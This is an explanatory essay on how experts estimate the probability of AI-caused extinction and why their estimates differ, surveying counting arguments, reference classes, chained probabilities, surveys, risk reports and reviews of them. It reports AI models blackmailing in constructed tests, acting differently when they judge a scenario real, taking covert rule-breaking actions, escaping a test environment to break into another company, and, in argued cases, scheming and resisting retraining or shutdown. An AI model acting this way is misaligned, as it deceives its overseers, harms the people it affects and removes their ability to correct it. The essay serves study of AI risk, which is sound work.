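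Mitchell argued that even discussing extinction was a dangerous distraction from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes argued that this assumes the resolution is false. A risk above 10% deserves attention even if that takes some away from other problems, while a "1-in-a-gazillion" risk deserves none. A reader objected in the comments that public attention is limited, so people have to rank problems. That is true, but ranking extinction against misinformation requires at least a rough idea of how likely extinction is.

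### A sceptic who grants the possibility

Some sceptics explicitly separate possibility from probability. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no probability. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, that extinction by a rogue superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility" but "extremely unlikely".

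Richards and colleagues argue for the second claim by looking at how one species drives another extinct, which it can do by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment. They find that none of these applies to current AI. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent AI would presumably want to keep people alive. To do without them, it would need a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories. Building one would take a long time, and people could intervene at each stage. Richards and colleagues call these stages "checkpoints".

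This is the right kind of argument for a probability claim because it gives reasons why the event would be hard to bring about. Its weak point is the phrase "as it stands". The people who signed the statement were worried about later systems, and the checkpoints protect humanity only if people notice them and are willing to stop. The essay also doesn't specify how unlikely "extremely unlikely" is, so a reader can't tell whether the claim is compatible with an estimate of 1%.

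Their argument is less convincing when they infer what other researchers believe. They suggest that researchers who thought extinction plausible would want to stop all AI research, so most researchers, who don't want this, must privately consider extinction a remote prospect. But people may keep working on something they consider dangerous because they hope to make it safer, or because they expect someone more careless to build it otherwise. Hubinger gave a figure above 10% while leading a safety team at a company that builds AI.

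### Errors on both sides

People can easily mistake "nobody has ruled this out" for "this is likely", as the computer scientist Cal Newport did in his response to Hubinger. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (to make it reliably do what people want) and was "not clearly on track to". Newport's response, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes the researchers as claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction that they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". But Anthropic could still find a plan later, and "more than 10%" does not mean "likely". Newport's title also misrepresents a warning about an accident as a threat.

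Even careful readers can be unsure which claim they are judging. One reader of an article by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, judged its arguments by asking whether existential risk "is likely", and often answered no. The reader then noticed that one argument mentioned a risk of only 5%, so that argument could not have been meant to show that catastrophe was likely.

The opposite error is to treat uncertainty as a reason to feel safe. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which he summarised as reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as new as AI, and that people should go ahead with it. If an enormous alien spaceship were approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what it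 would do, but that would not be a reason to feel safe.

A more defensible form of Cowen's argument is that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody should put much trust in a detailed story about how it kills everyone, and stopping AI also has downsides that nobody can foresee. That is a good reason to doubt somebody who is 95% sure of doom, but it doesn't justify a probability near zero, since being nearly certain of a good outcome also requires foreseeing AI's effects. Similarly, Gold's complaint that there is no evidence behind the 10% figure also counts against 0.01%, unless somebody has separate evidence for the lower figure.

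The philosopher Richard Chappell finds that people who confidently dismiss AI risk often leave it unclear what they are dismissing. They may be confident that the risk is negligible, or they may accept that it isn't and think people should ignore it anyway. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) considers both positions unreasonable, but they need different answers, the first drawing on facts about AI and the second on principles for acting under uncertainty.

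People also retreat from a strong claim to a weaker one when challenged, then later return to the strong one. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. A worried speaker might say that AI is going to kill everyone within a few years, but when questioned say only that nobody can rule it out. A sceptic might say that AI can't kill everyone, but when questioned say only that it is unlikely this decade. It's fine for speakers to change their minds, but they should then stop making the stronger claim. Axios' article on the three researchers makes a similar shift. It opens with a warning that AI could destroy humans this decade, but then states that "Nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat."

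Readers can mistake a scenario for a prediction. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, narrates month by month how companies might build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people keep control. Many readers took it as a prediction that the world would end on that timeline. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, but their median dates were later. The most likely year can still be improbable. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance and 2028 a 12% chance, and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. Kokotajlo could therefore consider 2027 the best single guess and still think superhuman AI would probably not arrive that year.

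The readers' mistake is understandable, because *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess and was published alongside forecasts. The mistake can also mislead sceptics. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, that will be some evidence against early dates, but it won't show that a later catastrophe is impossible or even unlikely.

### Two studies of why experts disagree

If wording caused the whole dispute, experts who defined their terms would agree. Two studies have tried to find out what else divides them.

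*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a short passage about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

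Before the reading, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still be worth worrying about. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AI "will eventually behave in a way that will destroy humans". Another complained that people rule catastrophe out as impossible. Both respondents could be right, even though they seem to disagree, because a catastrophe can be possible without being certain.

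Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think people overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The passages changed opinions little, whether they were arguments for the danger or text from an ordinary news article.

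Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The nine statements contain no probabilities or dates. Two people who disagree about whether the risks are "overstated" may have heard different statements of the risk.

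In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a much larger body of text, 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from 2018 to 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs to be incompatible, meaning that one person could not hold both.

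For each incompatible pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40% of these were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could stop bad ones, and 26% were forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve. Only 19% concerned present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Another 11% of the root disagreements concerned values. Optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly agree that it would be terrible and disagree about what would cause it.

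The study has several weaknesses. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the paired speakers never debated each other, so they had no chance to clear up misunderstandings. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the classification of disagreements.

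One of the study's examples shows why the 82% may be too high. The models summarised LeCun as concluding that catastrophic risks are "overstated and manageable". They summarised Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects AI to escape control, as concluding that controlling superintelligence is "effectively unsolvable" in the long run and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Yampolskiy's first claim contradicts LeCun's conclusion, but his second is compatible with it, because people manage many risks without being able to guarantee safety. Several of Yampolskiy's premises, such as that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, support only the second, weaker claim.

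### What clearer wording would not settle

LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree even if they stated their claims perfectly. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men's root disagreements include whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Byrnes traces his own disagreement with LeCun to a technical question. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, but Byrnes thinks the same design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people.

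In the September 2026 argument, Nathan Lambert and Hubinger also discuss the same event but give it very different probabilities. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, but he credits Hubinger with being clear, since "kill all humans" leaves little room for interpretation. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously.

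Much of the disagreement between Lambert and the worried researchers is about what will happen when AI does AI research. The worried researchers think that AI systems will improve their successors faster and faster, until nobody can monitor them. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI is superhuman in areas such as mathematics and software engineering but much weaker at intuition and creativity, and that people and organisations will slow down the rest of the work. A reader replied that OpenAI's models had already escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, without any runaway self-improvement. After going through Lambert's points, the reader guessed that the two of them simply disagreed about how capable future systems would become.

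Christiano's carefully worded statement that same week still leaves room for such a disagreement. Axios reports that he expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that he adds, "If that happens then most people could die." The first claim is a conditional forecast, and the second says only what is possible. Lambert could accept both and still think the overall risk is tiny, because he doubts that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence in the way the worried researchers expect. Byrnes and LeCun, by contrast, disagree about whether a particular design would keep a superintelligent system under control.

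## How arguments and tests are used to get from possible to probable

Nathan Lambert and Evan Hubinger have no record of past extinctions caused by AI to draw on, so each needs another way to get from "this could happen" to a probability. People mostly use four methods: counting the ways an AI could turn out, comparing AI with earlier events, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, and testing existing AI models.

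### Counting the cases

If 900 of 1,000 lottery tickets lose, a ticket drawn at random will probably lose. A counting argument about AI has the same form, with the goals an AI might have, or the systems that training might produce, in place of tickets.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the version of the argument about goals. People find it hard to specify what they want from an AI, as King Midas did with his wish. The AI will pursue intermediate goals such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its final goal unchanged, a tendency called instrumental convergence. It may also improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. When people notice that it has the wrong goal and try to correct it, the AI resists, and by then they can't overpower it.

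The argument relies on counting at the step about intermediate goals. The claim that nearly every final goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on is about the set of all goals. To conclude from it that a particular company's AI will probably resist shutdown, one must also assume that the AI's goal is picked more or less at random and that nothing else the AI wants outweighs its reason to stay on. For example, an AI could want to finish its task but want even more for people to be able to stop it.

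In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices a perfectly rational agent would tend to favour if its desires were selected at random. Gallow found that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. The last bias arises because a larger set of options is more likely to include the agent's favourite outcome. If one door leads to three possible outcomes and another door to one, and each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will take the first door 75% of the time.

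Gallow found no such general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Keeping options open leads to conflict with people only if the options that matter are ones people also want or need. But the result on desires gives some support to people worried about AI, because an AI that tends to protect its present desires will tend to resist retraining, which is how developers would fix a mistake.

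No company picks an AI's goals at random, so Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, counted the systems that training might produce. *Scheming AIs* (2023) is about "schemers", AIs that behave well during training as a way of gaining power later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI with almost any ambitious long-term goal could see that behaving well in training would help it reach that goal.
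2. Only a narrow range of goals would make an AI behave well for its own sake.
3. Among the possible systems that score well in training, schemers therefore outnumber the rest.
4. Training selects for high scores and has no strong preference between schemers and other high scorers.
5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith did not fully trust this strict version and relied more on a looser one. On that version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if people use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

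The third step depends on what "outnumber" means. Unlike lottery tickets, possible goals are infinite in number, so "most" of them has no meaning until somebody chooses a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the set gets. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of them do, because a cube with half the side has an eighth of the volume. Someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer either answer.

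Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by applying it to a case with a known result. Suppose a neural network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees 20 new pictures. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. Nearly all the functions that fit the training pictures would therefore fail on the new ones, so if the counting argument worked, networks should memorise their examples and learn nothing general, but they usually do well on new pictures. Belrose and Pope concluded that the same reasoning is worthless for predicting scheming, and put the probability of AI developing scheming by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

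Hubinger replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and far more settings produce simple, general functions than produce any particular piece of memorisation. Someone who counts settings, or gives more weight to simpler functions, would predict that networks generalise. Counting can therefore work in principle, but nobody knows what share of those settings produces schemers. Carlsmith's report also has arguments about how a goal might develop during training, and the objection about cats and dogs doesn't affect them.

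If counting provides no evidence, that removes one reason for giving 25%, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. To get so low, they rely on a further claim that networks tend to learn what their trainers reward without forming a separate hidden goal. Experiments can provide evidence about that claim because it concerns how training works, but they can't do the same for the set of all possible goals.

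### Comparing AI with what has happened before

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. A group of similar cases is called a reference class, and the share of those cases in which the event happened is the base rate. For AI, the difficulty is deciding which earlier cases are similar.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors didn't supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920, because owners had to redesign the factories around them. If AI spreads in the same way, its effects will take decades, and people will have time to notice and correct mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compares humanity with gorillas, whose survival now depends on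 what people do, mainly because people are more intelligent. He asks why humanity should expect to do better once it has built something more intelligent than itself.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, shows how much this choice matters. If an event has happened in s of n similar cases, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next one. The two counts of technologies in the table are invented for illustration. The last row covers four other human species that were alive when ours spread out of Africa: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and the small people of Flores and of Luzon.

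| Reference class | Cases | Ended in extinction | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important new technologies | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Technologies that people feared would end humanity | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Other human species that were alive when ours spread | 4 | 4 | 83% |

The formula is the same in every row, so the choice of class alone makes the results differ by a factor of about 400. Someone who already expects AI to be harmless will find the first row natural, and someone who expects it to replace humanity will prefer the last.

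Each class has faults that don't show in the numbers. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so people looking back will find no such case, however dangerous the past was. The human species are a poor match for AI in other ways. Archaeologists disagree about how far our ancestors caused the other species to disappear, and many living people carry some Neanderthal DNA. People also design AI systems, test them and decide where to use them, which Neanderthals did not do with *Homo sapiens*.

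Even a narrower class can contain very different outcomes. After people spread across the world, North America lost about 72% of its genera of large mammals and Africa about 18%. Climate probably contributed, but a common explanation is that Africa's animals had evolved alongside people and learned to avoid them. If that is right, the speed at which a more capable species arrives can matter as much as its capability. Someone who accepts the comparison with other species could then still reach a fairly low estimate of the risk if they expect AI to improve slowly.

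A precise base rate may not apply to a new kind of risk. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to calculate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. That is a good limit for asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people for the whole period, but it doesn't apply to AI systems that didn't exist during it.

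Arguing directly about how AI works does not avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. A person who reasons from the mechanics of training still assumes, without saying so, that new AI systems are like some familiar ones in relevant ways. Forecasters can at least make the choice explicit by using several classes, explaining how much weight each gets, and checking what each implies about events that come sooner.

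That check has given mixed results for AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) described an apparent acceleration in an "already-blistering pace of AI progress", which fits badly with any class in which technology improves slowly. But sudden progress has happened before. In a study of technological trends, AI Impacts found ten inventions or events that each brought more progress at once than a century of the earlier trend would have, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The researchers were looking for jumps, so the result shows that jumps happen but not how often. And Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is mainly about how fast people and organisations adopt AI, which can lag far behind what it can do.

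### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster who can't estimate the probability of a whole catastrophe may be able to estimate its parts. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that A, B and C all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and the pattern continues for any number of steps. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

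In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith applied this to the question of whether AI will seek power that nobody meant it to have and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the route to catastrophe into six steps.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
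| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
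| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, but by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities are enough to raise it about that much. If the first five become 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and the last stays at 95%, the product is 10%, though none has moved by more than 11 percentage points. A reader who finds Carlsmith's original numbers reasonable would probably find these reasonable too, and so couldn't use the method to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one with any confidence.

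Dividing the argument into steps doesn't guarantee agreement either. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to go through the same six steps. The philosopher David Thorstad's answers came to about 0.00002%. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave answers that came to at least 77%. Readers could still see which premises the others rejected. Carlsmith's total also leaves out some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, so a person could accept it and still give a higher probability to an AI catastrophe of any kind.

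The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four main ways. Scientific obstacles may prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If such systems do appear, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

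P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail).

If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also calculated this chance for several imaginary people. The first four columns of figures give the chance that each safeguard works once the previous ones have failed.

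| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four safeguards, this multiplies to a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, so two people can disagree far more about the chance that all four fail than about any single safeguard.

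Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view because they see serious obstacles to every safeguard. A ban has to hold worldwide, though each country has reason to break it. Oversight has to keep working as systems become more powerful, and even if safety methods are usually ahead of the dangers, there may be periods when they fall behind. If there were 50 such periods, each with a 2% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving them all would be 36%. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Anyone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity accepts a 20% chance that both fail. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must think that alignment or oversight would work in more than 75% of those cases.

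This is a fair challenge to somebody who dismisses the danger without saying what will prevent it. But the 50% figures are examples, not measurements. Cappelen and colleagues also look ahead a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. Their 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5.1%, which was for 2070, only by coincidence. An optimist might add a fifth way to survive, such as rival AIs keeping one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues treat that as a special case of oversight, but if it deserved a separate 20% chance, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

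It is easy to forget that each safeguard's chance of failing must be estimated on the condition that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose there are four safeguards, and someone thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each safeguard works 90% of the time if control is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard, so its overall chance of working is 50%. Multiplying the four failures as if they were independent gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. But all four safeguards fail 65.6% of the time if control is hard and almost never if it is easy, so the correct answer is about 33%.

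The formula still works if one uses the right conditional probabilities. Once the first safeguard has failed, there is a 90% chance that this is the hard world, so the chance that the second works falls from 50% to 18%. It is about 11% for the third and about 10% for the fourth. Real safeguards may well share causes of failure in this way. A government that doesn't take the danger seriously is unlikely to ban the research or to pay for good oversight.

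A long argument for catastrophe can also produce too low a probability if the estimate for each step doesn't assume that the earlier steps held. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won. A candidate who had survived four stages would have shown unusual strength, so his chances at the later ones should have been much better than even.

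Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that splitting almost any event into enough stages can make it look improbable, because people forget to update on the earlier stages, hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 98%, and overlook other routes to the same result. Six stages at 80% each give an overall probability of 26%, and twelve give 7%. Splitting a stage shouldn't change the overall probability, but few people adjust their answers carefully enough to prevent it. If an 80% stage becomes two equal ones, each should get about 89%.

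Multiplying probabilities can also raise the estimate of doom if someone lists the things that must go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued that survival requires many separate successes, and that failing at any one of them could be fatal. Six necessary successes at 80% each would leave only a 26% chance of survival. The calculation can't establish whether humanity needs all of its safeguards to work or just one, which depends on facts about the world.

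One test is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly, then in two steps, then in six. If the estimate keeps falling, the splitting is probably responsible. But a vivid story can also distort a direct estimate, as happened to Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, so a direct estimate isn't necessarily better. Sceptics and worried experts disagree about how far to trust a long chain of reasoning, even when they can't find a faulty step.

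### Testing the models that exist

Experiments on current AI models provide evidence that the other methods lack. They can support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a model did something dangerous at least once in a setting researchers constructed. A stronger claim is that it does so at a measured rate in a defined set of tests. The strongest is that it will cause harm when people use it, which also depends on how often dangerous situations arise and whether anyone stops the model in time.

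Researchers can't tell from a single example how often something happens, just as one winning lottery ticket doesn't show how many others are winners. They can estimate a rate by repeating a test, but that rate applies only to the situations they tested.

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an assistant at a fictional firm, in a conflict where blackmail could serve its purposes. In one version Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates came from a scenario that the researchers had designed to leave few other options. The researchers reported knowing of no such behaviour in real use.

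Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a broader study later that year. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, across many different tests. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases before special training and 0.4% after. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. A rate from a varied set of tests is better evidence of a model's general tendencies than the 96% is, but it is an average that depends on which tests the researchers chose.

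To get from such a rate to harm in use, one has to multiply again:

expected harmful acts = number of tasks × chance that a task presents the opportunity × chance that the model takes it × chance that nothing stops it.

Suppose people give a model a billion tasks a year, one task in a million presents a serious opportunity, and safeguards miss a tenth of the attempts. If the model acts on 13% of its opportunities, it would commit 13 serious acts a year. If it acts on 0.4%, it would commit about one every two and a half years. Only the 13% and the 0.4% come from the experiments. If the opportunity arises in one task in a thousand instead, the model would commit a thousand times as many serious acts at either rate.

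In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticise research on scheming by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe once made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers believed she had invented a word, but she may have named the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers on scheming repeat three mistakes from that time: they read human motives into what they observe, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. *Lessons from a Chimp* recommends defining hypotheses in advance and comparing the results with proper controls.

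Their criticism counts most against claims about what a model wants. A model that writes a threatening email may be pursuing its own survival, or it may be continuing a story in which a threat seems to come next. The difference is important for predicting behaviour in new situations, but the person who receives the email suffers the same harm either way. AI researchers can also repeat their experiments thousands of times, which the ape researchers could not do. The comparison of o3 before and after training is already closer to a controlled experiment than to a collection of anecdotes.

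Low failure rates in tests can also mislead. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.1%, by a common statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce a million failures. The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. A model's statement may not reveal what drove its behaviour, but a gap that large makes it unsafe to assume that test results will hold in use.

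Accidents outside the tests avoid this problem. In September 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He told the senators that policymakers need factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The break-in showed that models can harm an outside company without anyone having intended it, which a constructed test can't show. But a list of incidents doesn't include the ones nobody noticed, or the number of times nothing went wrong. It also can't show how likely a much larger disaster is, because nobody knows how the frequency of accidents falls as their size increases.

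AI companies now combine tests, incidents and argument into formal assessments, and they usually express the result in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's rating was still "very low" in February 2026. In August Anthropic raised it to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can tell that the assessed risk rose but not by how much, because neither rating has a number attached.

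Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches the August rating through eight main claims, many of which state a probability in words. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models do have it. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 10% and 60% gets a 4% chance that such misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail against it, while a reader who follows the same argument but takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% gets 0.4%.

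Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely": experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way the company trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. Two of the four would each support only "somewhat unlikely" on their own. Together, the four justify more confidence, but how much more depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if models can tell when they are being tested, the company may have misjudged both the earlier models and the current ones. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

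METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In March 2026, it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model's awareness of being tested could weaken them (METR, 2026). Its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

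That doubt matters more than the agreement about the word "low". An assessment supports a low probability only to the extent that it would probably have come out differently in a dangerous case. If a smoke alarm would stay silent whether or not there was a fire, its silence is no evidence of safety. Jurkovic and colleagues had other grounds for their conclusion, because a model without the ability to cause a catastrophe can't cause one, whatever its goals are.

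The review was also limited. METR, which calls it "relatively lightweight", worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

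A low risk that depends on limited abilities doesn't carry over to more capable models. A year earlier, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), made the same distinction between present and future systems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones. Someone can consistently accept both the test results and the worry, because the tests measure today's models and a p(doom) is mostly about models that don't exist yet.

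Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. She thinks nobody can put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly become far more capable. Tests of dangerous abilities are more conclusive, since completing a difficult task shows that a model can do it, and some forecasters treat such results as evidence that could change their minds. These tests can establish that a model could do serious damage, but to estimate whether it will, a forecaster also needs evidence about what the model tends to do, who will use it, and what would stop it.

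## How explicit probabilities are elicited

A forecaster who uses base rates, chains of steps or tests of today's models must still make a final judgement. Elicitation methods get such judgements from people as numbers that others can compare and, where possible, check. An organiser defines an event, sets a time horizon and any conditions, prepares and asks the forecasters, combines their answers and later scores them. The organiser's choices can change the final percentage by a factor of ten or more.

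The Forecasting Research Institute follows these steps about once a month with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. Some 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

### Defining the event

Forecasters need a rule for deciding afterwards whether an event happened. For a question about scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, LEAP's organisers named the group that runs the test as their source. They also said they would consult at least three outside experts if that group stopped publishing credible scores.

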